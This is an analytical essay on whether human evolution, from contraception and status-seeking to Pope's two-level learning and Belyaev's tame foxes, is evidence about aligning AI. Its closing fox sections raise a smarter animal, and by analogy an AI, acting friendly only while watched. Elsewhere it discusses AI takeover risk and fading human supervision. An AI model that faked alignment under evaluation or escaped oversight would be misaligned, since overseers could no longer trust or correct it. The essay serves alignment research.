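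A small family could still maximize fitness if well-educated, well-funded children went on to have more children themselves. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 1995 with data from a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, whereas the hypothesis predicted that men with moderate-sized families would. Growing up in a large family did reduce children's education and income somewhat, but not enough to lower the number of grandchildren.

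The benefit might take more than two generations to appear, so a 2012 study by Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Across four generations, people who had fewer children did not have more descendants, but their descendants did better socially and economically, especially when the family was well off to begin with. Parents who limit their families in such societies appear to give up some of their own fitness to make their children more successful.

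Symons also cites evidence from outside rich countries, in fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis. Both drugs had reached the Efe recently, though the mechanism that makes them rewarding is ancient. Some Efe walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day to get a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers acquired fewer goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to find wives.

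The gap is easiest to calculate for sperm donation. Suppose a man carries one copy of some gene. Each of his biological children inherits it with probability 1/2, whoever raises the child. If he raises two children at home, they carry 2 × 1/2 = 1 copy on average. If he fathers 100 children through a sperm bank, they carry 100 × 1/2 = 50 copies. The gap persists in the next generation if every child has two children. The father of two then has four grandchildren, each with a 1/4 chance of carrying the gene, so they carry 1 copy on average. The donor has 200 grandchildren, who carry 50. Even if 98 of the donor's 100 children died young, he would match the father of two.

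Men who wanted reproductive fitness would pay to donate sperm, but sperm banks pay donors. In 2015 the New Statesman reported that the UK Sperm Bank had nine donors and was trying to recruit more by appealing to male vanity.

Sperm banks turn away most applicants, so nine donors at one bank don't prove a lack of interest in donating. Acceptance rates run from about 1% to 10%, and customers pass over many of the men who are accepted. At a 5% acceptance rate, an applicant's expected number of gene copies falls from 50 to 2.5, and limits on families per donor reduce it further. But applying takes little effort and doesn't prevent a man from also having children at home. Few men have had their sperm tested to see whether they qualify.

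These data show that people do not maximize fitness. They are weaker evidence about what people want instead. Symons warns that counting offspring reveals little about the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and a couple with one child might have stopped because of money, exhaustion or infertility.

### Cannell's case for success

There are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees and more than eight billion people. Cannell thinks this comparison settles the question in evolution's favour. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. The anthropologist John Tooby made a milder version of the point decades earlier. Symons reports his remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because their population has grown so much.

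Pessimists about AI fear that people will train systems to serve humanity and get systems that wipe it out, which would reduce the score to zero. Cannell replies that the growth of the human brain was a similar gamble. Apes clever enough to see through their own instincts might have stopped having children and died out, but their population exploded instead. Cannell compares complaining about contraception to faulting one component of a machine that works superbly. Human drives form several layers of protection, so any one of them can fail in many individuals without much harm to the species. If the others began to fail too often, the genes of people who deliberately seek descendants would become more common. Cannell adds that equivalents of the condom are at least 5,000 years old, and the human population grew enormously anyway.

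The main reply in the comments is that Cannell uses the wrong measure. Selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, and a gene can do that while the total number of organisms falls. One commenter illustrates this with two genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce more than others do, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce a little less. Gene B leaves its carriers with fewer offspring but helps the species as a whole reproduce more.

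In a hypothetical population of 1,000 organisms, 100 carry a gene. Without the gene's effects, each organism would leave one offspring. If it is gene A, its carriers have 10% more offspring, but everyone's offspring fall by 0.2% for every 1% of the population that carries it. If it is gene B, its carriers have 10% fewer offspring, but everyone's offspring rise by 0.2% for every 1% of the population that carries it.

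| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per carrier | 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078 | 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918 |
| Offspring per non-carrier | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Carriers in the next generation | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Size of the next generation | 990 | 1,010 |
| Offspring each if everyone carries the gene | 0.88 | 1.08 |

Gene A spreads until everyone has it, and the population then shrinks by 12% per generation. Gene B would have made the species flourish, but it dies out. Something like gene A may explain why there are trees. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, they all shade each other, and each puts energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

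Humans do badly by this standard because they pass up opportunities, often knowingly, to increase their genes' share of the next generation. Another commenter objects that the standard gives absurd results, since a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten while raising its own share to 100% would earn a perfect score. Cannell argues instead that selection works on groups and species as well as on genes, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their hosts' expense.

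The standard describes which genes spread, so it can count near-extinction as success, however strange that seems. The commenter who described genes A and B accepts that species compete too, but tells Cannell that most selection takes place between genes within a species. The commenter also grants that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers when a species is expanding into new territory, though only until the territory is full. Humans have been expanding since they began to farm, so their numbers may reflect room to grow as much as any alignment with genetic fitness. Another comment measures success by total body mass and finds that cattle beat humans because humans breed them for food, which doesn't show that cattle want to be numerous.

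Much of the remaining dispute is about how much counts as success. One commenter guesses that the future will contain about 1% of what it would contain if humans truly cared about copying their genes, and calls that a failure. Cannell calls it a success, because he counts only extinction or something close to it as failure. He observes that nobody thinks the world's richest person has failed at being rich by owning $100 billion out of a possible $100 trillion. This is a low standard for AI. If humanity survived with 1% of what it might have had, most people would prefer that to extinction but would not call it a triumph of alignment.

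### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, rejects the premise, shared by Cannell and his critics, that there was a single thing for humans to be aligned with. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Out of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene, 48 carry one light and one "dark", and 16 carry two dark. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough, which are all of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. Each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs.

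The light gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark gene goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly she favoured them, so it would be odd to say that she was trying to maximize the moths' fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. Soot from English factories once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later made pale moths harder to see again. Selection favoured dark moths and then pale ones, with no constant target.

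On this view, selection favoured people who cared about sex, children, status and much else, and people still care about those things. Sotala also disputes the usual story, told in *AGI Ruin*, that contraception was part of a late burst of technology that broke the link between human desires and fitness. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because children need years of care to survive, and foragers have long used that fact to limit their families. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents disposed of about one child in five. Researchers who lived with the Ayoreo of Bolivia counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, for whom children are useful workers, tend to have larger families. A modern couple who decide they can afford only one child may be judging how many children they can support, much as their ancestors did.

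Sotala concludes that an AI trained towards one constant target might stay closer to it than humans did to their shifting mixture of targets. One critic replied that although the moths' colour changed, selection always favoured whichever colour helped them survive and breed, just as a program learning Go abandons tactics that no longer work while the reward for winning stays the same. In answer, Sotala accepted the weak claim that once a mind has goals, it acts on them regardless of why it acquired them, so its behaviour may drift from the intended result by some unknown amount. He does not think the human record supports the stronger claim that the drift will be so large that the intended goal becomes unrecognizable.

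The weak claim is enough for the fitness argument as this report states it. But Sotala's moth example undermines the word "failed". Symons similarly wrote that the maximizing of fitness exists neither in the organism's design nor in any designer. If nobody set fitness as a target, humans did not miss it the way a badly trained AI would miss what its developers wanted.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, proposes a broader target. Natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks at the bottom of a mountain and ideas that stay in people's heads. Humanity might spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years, so perhaps it is remarkably well aligned with selection in this sense. But selection within a species can favour individuals who are driving it to extinction, as gene A shows. Almost any ambition is also easier to achieve if you survive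 and acquire resources, so creatures with all sorts of goals would try to spread through the galaxy. Their success would show that they were capable, but it would be very little evidence about whether anyone could have given them a particular goal.

Grace's proposal also illustrates that human history does not determine the real standard for whether evolution aligned humans. History so far fits "make copies of DNA", "make copies of the information in DNA" and "keep existing" equally well. If people one day move their minds onto computers, they will fail by the first standard, may succeed by the second if they take their genetic information with them, and will do very well by the third.

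### Status as a target

Even if evolution did not make people want fitness, it may have given them some other abstract goal. Eli Tyre (2024), in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, points out that people recognize and pursue status in settings with no ancestral equivalent. An academic may spend thirty years building a citation record, and a teenager may work just as hard for a reputation on an internet forum. Money, military success and technical skill can all bring status, depending on the culture, and people adapt their plans to what their culture rewards.

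After heavy criticism, Tyre narrowed his point. He now used status to argue against one explanation of evolution's failure, and no longer as evidence that evolution had aligned humans or that alignment is easy. On this account, genes can attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin, and never to an abstract concept. Male sexual attraction fits the explanation, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually finds her no less attractive. The desire for status does not fit it, because no list of sights and sounds covers everything that brings prestige.

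Tyre himself had already raised the most serious difficulty, which is that we may call something "status" because people pursue it. In that case, people could not have failed to pursue status. Grooming is a mark of rank in some primates, but a human who learns this feels no urge to be groomed, so people evidently don't pursue status in general. They pursue the human kind, which we have defined by watching humans. One critic added that most people have several loosely related motives concerning status, and that nobody has defined it precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

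Another reply suggests that the brain may produce a reward when someone we admire feels pleased while thinking about us, and that this reward may then spread to similar situations. This would explain how a desire that starts in face-to-face encounters can extend to internet forums. It would also limit what the example shows about alignment, because the mechanism relies on the overlap between "I am happy" and "you are happy", and no such overlap exists for inclusive fitness. The example is still evidence against the view that evolved desires can only be about things we directly sense.

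### A god who breeds humans

Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, asks instead what it would take to align humans successfully. He imagines a god who wants humans to care about inclusive fitness above everything else. The god is omnipotent but only as clever as a present-day human. It can kill, clone and reward people as it likes, but it doesn't know how to rewire their brains.

A god who wanted humans to value genetic fitness might begin by punishing people for pursuing its proxies, for instance by making anyone who uses a condom permanently infertile. Over many generations this could make people hate condoms, but it would not make them love fitness, and contraception already leaves people with fewer descendants. The god might then teach every child that spreading their genes is the highest good. Religions show that such teaching can work, but also that doctrines change over the centuries.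 Some people would believe sincerely and others would conform to avoid trouble. The god could tell them apart by moving them to a society that despised fitness, but it could not guarantee that the sincere believers' children would believe too.

A more drastic plan is to breed humans who can sense whether sex will lead to conception. Before a couple have sex, the god asks them whether it will lead to a child, then clones some of those who answer correctly and kills some of those who don't. It reverses time afterwards so that fear of the question doesn't discourage people from having sex. After enough generations, humans know instinctively whether they are about to conceive, and the god can begin to favour those who have sex only when they are. Even then, the plan produces only people who value fertile sex, and they may not care about their nieces, who also matter to inclusive fitness.

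Barnett's last plan is to breed people who easily learn the concept of inclusive fitness while growing up and then care about whatever they have learned, much as children learn their culture's idea of gender and later feel attracted to one. He guesses this might take tens to thousands of generations. The god would still have to worry that people were only pretending to care, because everyone has a reason to pretend in a society that admires fitness.

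Humans wanted food, warmth and company long before they could have wanted inclusive fitness, a concept that depends on ideas Mendel introduced in the 1860s and Hamilton in the 1960s. Any new goal has to compete with those older desires. Barnett's scenario makes it plausible that selective breeding is a poor way to install a precise goal, but it doesn't show that the goal could not exist. The god in the scenario fails partly because it doesn't understand brains, and a god who understood them wouldn't need selective breeding.

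### How likely, and how bad

None of this evidence supports the claim that a mind shaped for X cannot want X. If Tyre is right about what people pursue, the human desire for status suggests that a blind process can even give a whole species a fairly abstract aim. People who deliberately maximize their fitness are weaker evidence that such a process can produce a mind that wants X, because they got that goal from modern biology after selection had shaped their minds.

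The commenter who stated Claims 1 and 2 under Cannell's post offers two more about difficulty. Claim 3 is that if a learning algorithm rewards X and nobody takes special care over alignment, the trained model has a ___ probability of failing catastrophically to achieve X, with the number left blank. The commenter believes Soares would put it above 90% for advanced AI. The commenter's own estimate is perhaps 50% for the algorithms they expect developers to use, but they decline to give one for learning algorithms in general. Humans have not failed catastrophically at fitness so far, but this is one result from one unusual algorithm, so it can't establish the probability for other algorithms.

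Claim 4 is that a model that wants Y, where Y is closely related to X, will produce a lot of X. This held for the Sumerian father, whose love for his family presumably did a lot to spread his genes. The commenter expects it to hold less often as a mind becomes more powerful, because a mind that can invent new technology and remake the world can reach situations where X and Y are barely related. Contraception weakened the relationship slightly, and minds that run on computers without any DNA would weaken it far more.

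Someone asked Cannell to imagine a single superintelligence that cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having descendants. Cannell did not expect the result to be good enough to call a success. He compared it to a medieval man taking over the world by magic, and put the chance that human genes would still flourish afterwards at 50% to 90%. He is more hopeful about the actual future because he expects many AI systems to share power, so that their selfish aims conflict while the slight goodwill in each adds up. Even on the most favourable reading of human evolution, a single dominant AI as loyal to us as we are to our genes would bring up to a 50% risk of disaster. The comparison also depends on training an AI being similar enough to natural selection, which the researcher Quintin Pope denies.

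## How far natural selection resembles the training of AI

Natural selection and AI training both repeatedly favour whatever does better by some measure, and both can produce a capable mind that nobody designed in detail. The fitness argument relies on this resemblance to draw a lesson about AI systems from humans. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the two processes work so differently that nobody should use human evolution to forecast AI progress.

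| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide the building of a brain | Weights, which directly determine what the network does |
| How often | Once a generation | Many thousands of times in one run |
| Signal | How many offspring an organism leaves | A score, plus a calculation of how each weight affected it |
| Source of experience | Whatever world the organism is born into | Texts and tasks that developers choose |
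| Inspection and second attempts | None | Developers can test the network, return to a saved copy and train again |
| Aim | None | Whatever the developers intend |

Training uses a much more precise signal than natural selection does. When a lion kills a gazelle, all of the gazelle's genes lose a carrier, including any excellent genes for digestion. Selection separates good genes from bad ones only over many generations, as each gene turns up in many different animals. Training calculates a separate correction for every weight. Pope calls this white-box optimization and thinks it gives much better control than a black-box process, even if the people using it have no idea how the network works inside. But the precise control is over the score. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same score, so the corrections do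 not favour either.

Developers can reduce that problem by choosing the data. If they notice the ambiguity, they can add a few mazes with blue doors. Nobody could similarly add ice cream to our ancestors' environment to teach them that sweet food isn't always nourishing. Developers can also test the trained system and retrain it, though this helps only with faults they notice. Yudkowsky worries about faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough to make them fatal.

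Selection also tends to produce motives without a developer supplying them. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, even alien life would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists about AI reply that this argument does not apply to machines, because they have a different origin.

### Pope's two levels of learning

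Genes specify a brain that can learn and what that brain finds rewarding or painful, but they don't store what a person learns, such as French or the location of a well. Pope therefore describes evolution as a process with two levels. In most species, the members of each generation learn a great deal and then die without passing any of it on. The genes of the more successful parents become slightly more common, and the next generation starts learning from scratch.

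Pope calculates how unequal the two levels are. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. In that time each brain makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates, or about 1.2 billion as Pope gives it, while the genes get one. Human culture then allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Suppose only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation's lasting store of knowledge. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000, so culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

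This assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because brains seem to learn by a better method, but he gives no measurement. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too high. If only one part in 10 million of what a brain learned reached the next generation, culture would still be about 120 times as fast as selection.

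On this account, learning had always been fast, but nearly all of what was learned had been lost. Humans leapt ahead by keeping more of it, not because their brains suddenly became far better at learning. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable loss to prevent. They use small networks to settle the details, then put most of their computing power into one large network. They don't train millions of small networks for a billion steps each, delete them all, make a slight change to the code and start again. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

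Developers usually train a new model from scratch, which resembles a generation dying. But each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If, for illustration, every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of the newest model's computation. Recovering all that work would be useful, but it would not speed up progress by a factor of 100,000.

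Researchers have also deliberately tried training on two levels. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner level. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat the human sharp left turn by the same mechanism would have to do three strange things: build an inner learner whose rewards did not refer to human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses live landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents.

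One reader pointed out that human progress seems to have jumped at least twice, first when humans began to behave like modern humans and again after they took up farming. Humans had culture before they farmed, so acquiring it can't fully explain the second jump. Pope grants that human progress had many causes, including a favourable environment and not being a purely aquatic species. He maintains that his conclusion about AI still follows as long as a large amount of wasted learning was one of the necessary conditions. He would need to identify another large amount of wasted learning to explain the farming jump in the same way.

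### New training runs

People who make the fitness argument often treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, when people use the finished system. On this view, humans resemble an AI that behaved well in training and badly afterwards. Pope rejects this description because brains learn throughout life. A child in Stockholm today has learned in a city from the start, not on the savannah first. She and a Stone Age child are like two training runs that use the same learning rules on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently.

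If Pope is right, contraception and ice cream are poor evidence that a trained network will behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. They show instead that the same innate rewards can produce different behaviour in different surroundings.

Pope's account also places the failure in what the brain's rewards track. They concern things such as sweetness and pain, never inclusive fitness itself, so no brain was ever trained on fitness. Pope considers the resulting mismatch between fitness and human values easy to predict. AI training adjusts the network directly according to the score. Developers could still create a similar mismatch if they chose a score that only roughly tracks what they want, but they can revise it as soon as they see the problem, whereas evolution could not intervene when a child's development was going wrong.

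The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this less reassuring than Pope does. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he observes that if a mind's aims depend heavily on the details of its training, they may keep changing as developers train more capable systems on new data with new techniques. Pope replied that alignment could hardly come from anything but training, and that programmers choose the data and conditions. Both points seem correct. Developers have a kind of control that evolution lacked, but they need to use it well every time they train a new system.

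### Does a known mechanism cancel the evidence?

Mowshowitz's main objection is that a comparison can still be evidence when the mechanisms differ. People often forecast from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and the mechanism in those cases rarely matches the new one exactly. If a known difference in mechanism were enough to disqualify a comparison, we would have to throw out most such forecasts. He asks us to imagine that civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Seeing this would surely have made anyone more hopeful about AI, so the actual history should make us at least a little less hopeful.

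Pope replied in terms of probabilities. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to there being a general factor that makes sharp left turns common wherever one process builds another that learns. If the factor exists, the human jump was bound to happen. How much the jump should raise that probability then depends on how likely the jump would have been without the factor.

| Probability of the human jump without a general factor | Probability of a general factor after observing the jump |
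|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 |

Pope thinks the last row is about right, because the two-level structure would have produced the jump anyway. He called Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible. Mowshowitz agreed that an outcome that was certain in advance is no evidence, but he did not find the alternative so hard to imagine. He also thought most people would not have predicted the human jump before seeing it.

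Pope already knew the outcome when he worked out his explanation, so a probability very close to 1 is hard to justify. The evidence from evolution is therefore probably weak but not worthless.

They also disagreed about the three strange things a developer would have to do. Mowshowitz asked why the inner learner would have to be deliberate, or a billion times stronger, when being better at the things that matter might be enough. Supervision might also fail. Reproductive fitness, for example, constrains culture, since communities of monks and nuns have few children and so stay small, but it has not kept culture aligned with fitness. Pope replied that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, not every way AI could become misaligned.

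### Culture before humans

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope has the history wrong, because animals could pass on what they learned, or its results, long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. Kulveit takes them to be machinery for copying behaviour. If monkeys already had such machinery, it would be surprising that an enormous and easy gain from passing on knowledge was still available when humans came along.

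Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second kind of evolution. Once each idea spread, on average, to more than one new person, ideas could multiply, vary and compete as genes do. This search ran faster than genetic evolution and led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists.

To show why the difference matters, Kulveit imagines a world in which any ancestor who repeats exactly the right string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The ancestors might have had plenty of capacity to pass on the string long before anyone found it. Progress would then jump when someone did, and the size of the jump would not depend on how much learning had been wasted.

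It is hard to tell from modern people which story is true. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees, but about ten thousand generations of living with culture may have selected for that ability. Kulveit compares judging early humans by modern children to inferring from modern chihuahuas that their wolf ancestors had a surplus of harmlessness.

A commenter defended Pope by pointing out that a beaver dam contains no instructions for building a better dam, and that imitation conveys how to do something but not why it works. Pope's argument would still hold if he had written that animals fail to build on what earlier generations learned, rather than that they lose it all. This seems a reasonable correction to his account of waste, but it makes the crucial step the point at which knowledge starts to accumulate, and an AI system might pass such a point too. Kulveit's uncertainty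 is equally a problem for pessimists. If nobody understands why human culture took off, nobody can confidently infer from it that AI will do the same. Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

### The designer who went away

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that genetic evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write to set up a learning system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Evolution would then correspond, at most, to an automatic search for a few good settings in the code.

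Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them brains that can learn, a liking for sugar, an aversion to injury and many other sensible drives. She tests the design in Africa, where people behave more or less as fitness requires. Then she leaves for 100,000 years, or about 5,000 generations.

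When Ev returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the appetites she designed. They use their drive to explore on video game landscapes, and some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Their brains are basically the same as before, but their surroundings have changed, mostly because people invented things she had never considered. Byrnes thinks programmers who carefully design an AI's drives may be similarly surprised if the AI can also invent new technology and ideas.

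This version avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs, because each person in the story learns from scratch from Ev's rewards and Ev is still surprised. It also gives Ev an aim, which natural selection lacked.

Pope's account of progress is mostly about passing ideas on, but Byrnes thinks progress also requires selecting the good ideas and building on them without limit. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens, they will come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. An AI with this ability in every field could keep changing its own situation, as humans have done. Byrnes calls the arrival of that ability a "sharp left turn", even if it takes years.

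Unlike Ev, who did not check on anyone for 100,000 years, developers can watch their systems, examine their internal workings and correct them. Byrnes calls this an important point, but he doubts that people will stay closely involved once AI systems can make discoveries on their own. One reader added that Ev's instructions were extremely crude. A language model learns from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt about their experiences. Together, these describe human wishes far better than a taste for sugar describes fitness. That should make it much easier for an AI to know what people want, though it could know this without caring.

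Byrnes leans towards pessimism about the outcome, but his story does not imply that Ev's task was impossible. She had no way to make fitness an explicit goal in anyone's mind. Developers might find a way to do the equivalent, and Byrnes says there is no historical precedent for how well that would work.

### Training in 2026

Pope was writing about the models of early 2023. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Some tasks take an AI agent hours, and the score may come only at the end. This makes the training signal sparser and a little more like the one in natural selection.

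It also creates something like Pope's inner level. While an agent works, it learns useful things, such as which file contains the bug, and keeps them in its context window, the text it can consult. That learning normally disappears when the task ends. Kulveit's 2023 example was to explain something new to GPT-4, then open a new chat and check whether the model had retained it. Suppose an agent produces a million words and symbols in one attempt before training next adjusts its weights. That is far more than one, though only about a thousandth of the number of updates that Pope assigns to a human generation.

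An important difference from natural selection is that training strengthens the particular steps that led to a good score, so some of what the agent worked out during the task reaches its weights. By contrast, an animal's genes don't record what it learns, so a fox that learns to open a gate, for example, does not pass the trick on genetically.

Agents can also leave notes for one another, and developers train new models on text that older models wrote, both of which resemble culture. Pope foresaw the second practice and considered it the riskier of his two routes to rapid progress, because a model gets its values mainly from its data and repeated rounds could move those values away from human ones. He didn't expect a sudden gain as large as the one humans made, because he saw no large amount of wasted learning to recover. What agents learn and then lose at the end of each task might be such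 a source, though much of it is probably of no use to anyone else.

Pope's other route was AI research by AI systems, which he expected to speed up progress sharply around the time they contributed more than humans. AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Pope hoped that people could experiment along the way. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances and expected none of the 88 pairs to clash catastrophically, although he thought researchers should check. Mowshowitz objects that such checks may reveal little about much more capable systems, and that AI systems working out how to train other AI systems is very similar to humans working out how to teach other humans. If this compressed progress into a few years, he would call it a sharp enough turn.

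Byrnes thinks the closer human equivalent of AI research by AI would be early humans breeding cleverer children. Humans instead went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. In early 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not yet, to any significant degree, select ideas and build on them without limit. That judgement is out of date at least for mathematics, where AI has since solved long-standing open problems. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof but cannot check a moral argument or a military strategy in the same way.

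All this brings training closer to Pope's two-level picture than it was in 2023. But developers still choose the tasks, set the scores and decide when to stop, so his condition that nobody supervises the inner learner is not met. That could gradually change if developers hand more of those decisions to AI.

### Breeding foxes to like people

Animal breeders also shape minds by selection, but they decide in advance what to select for. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* recommends their work as an analogy for AI training. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to improve its score. Dogs suit the lives people arranged for them, and nobody considers it a flaw that they don't maximize their genetic fitness in every possible environment. The post argues that it matters just as little if a language model doesn't want its reward signal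 in every situation. The better question is how closely the animal or the model matches what its makers chose to select for.

The best-known attempt to breed an animal for its attitude to people began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting foxes for tameness alone. He began with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure. Starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter tested it monthly by offering it food while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, each fox received a final grade. Foxes that fled or bit got the lowest grade, and those that wagged their tails and whined in a friendly way got a higher one. By the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a new top grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked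 people as dogs do.

In later years, only about 4 or 5% of the males and 20% of the females bred. The share of elite foxes rose as follows, with the first figure from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* and the others from Trut.

| Generation | Elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| About 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The researchers did not train the foxes, which lived mostly in cages and had only brief contact with people. To separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, they gave newborn pups to different mothers and transplanted embryos. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter. Under a standard rule of breeding, if the effects of the genes simply add up and the chosen parents score 10 points above average for tameness, their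 pups will score about 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points above it, and the next round of selection will start from that higher average.

By 1999 the project had bred about 45,000 foxes. Several tame ones had escaped for days, but all eventually came back. This may be weak evidence of loyalty, because Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild.

The experiment became famous partly because some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Belyaev believed that selection for tameness had caused these changes by altering genes that control hormones and development. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s and where several of the supposedly new traits had already appeared.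 Even in the tame population, only 12% of foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% for each among unselected foxes. In such small populations, chance alone could produce large genetic differences.

A later study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports part of this criticism. It found that skulls differed more between wild and farmed foxes than between ordinary farmed foxes and tame ones. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues set too strict a test for which traits count as signs of domestication.

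These critics can all accept that selection made the foxes friendlier, and Lord and colleagues do accept that the tame foxes carry heritable differences in social development. The foxes' earlier history matters more for explaining how quickly they changed. A photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one of his Canadian farm foxes in his arms, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to Russia. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* also presents the quick response over the first ten generations as a strong sign that selection acted on genetic differences already present in the founders.

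Breeders had less success with river otters caught in the wild. Trut reports that only 8 of 50 contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues say that the researchers eventually gave up. So the fox experiment shows that selection can greatly strengthen an existing friendly tendency, but it is weaker evidence that selection could create one from nothing. This may be less of a problem for AI developers, because a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, which describes plenty of friendly behaviour, before anyone trains it to be helpful.

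The foxes are an awkward case for the fitness argument. Their breeders selected for friendliness towards people, with no access to the animals' brains, and largely succeeded. This is evidence that someone deliberately shaping a mind can do much better than natural selection's record with fitness suggests.

But Belyaev's foxes never became more capable than the people who bred them. They could not change their surroundings as humans did, so nobody learned what they would have wanted in an environment they had shaped themselves. The same is true of dogs and cats. One commenter finds it encouraging that even cats, which never had to cooperate with people as hunting dogs did, do not generally scheme against their owners, though a cat that wanted to would have little chance of success.

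The tameness test would also have been less reliable if the foxes had been more intelligent. A fox does not know that the person reaching into its cage is deciding whether it will breed, so it cannot pass by pretending to be friendly. A more intelligent animal that understood the test might behave like a member of the domesticated elite only while the experimenter was present.

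## Evidence from people who can be trusted

Unlike Belyaev's foxes, people usually know when they are being judged, so the trust argument depends on those who stay honest or kind when they could safely stop. In 2022 Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers had neglected these people. Humans are the only known general intelligences that come to care about others, and they do so through a real process that researchers can study.

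Turner contrasts this with a more common approach. A researcher who wonders how to build an AI that values diamonds might start from an idealized mathematical agent and speculate about how to give it that goal, which may never work. But some humans already value diamonds, so some process must turn a newborn's brain into the brain of an adult who wants them. Turner grants that this process may be too complicated to understand at present, and suggests returning to it whenever researchers discover something new about how minds learn.

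Trustworthy people prove that trustworthy minds can exist. If Turner and Pope are right, developers might also learn from these people a method for creating such minds.

### How a brain could learn to care

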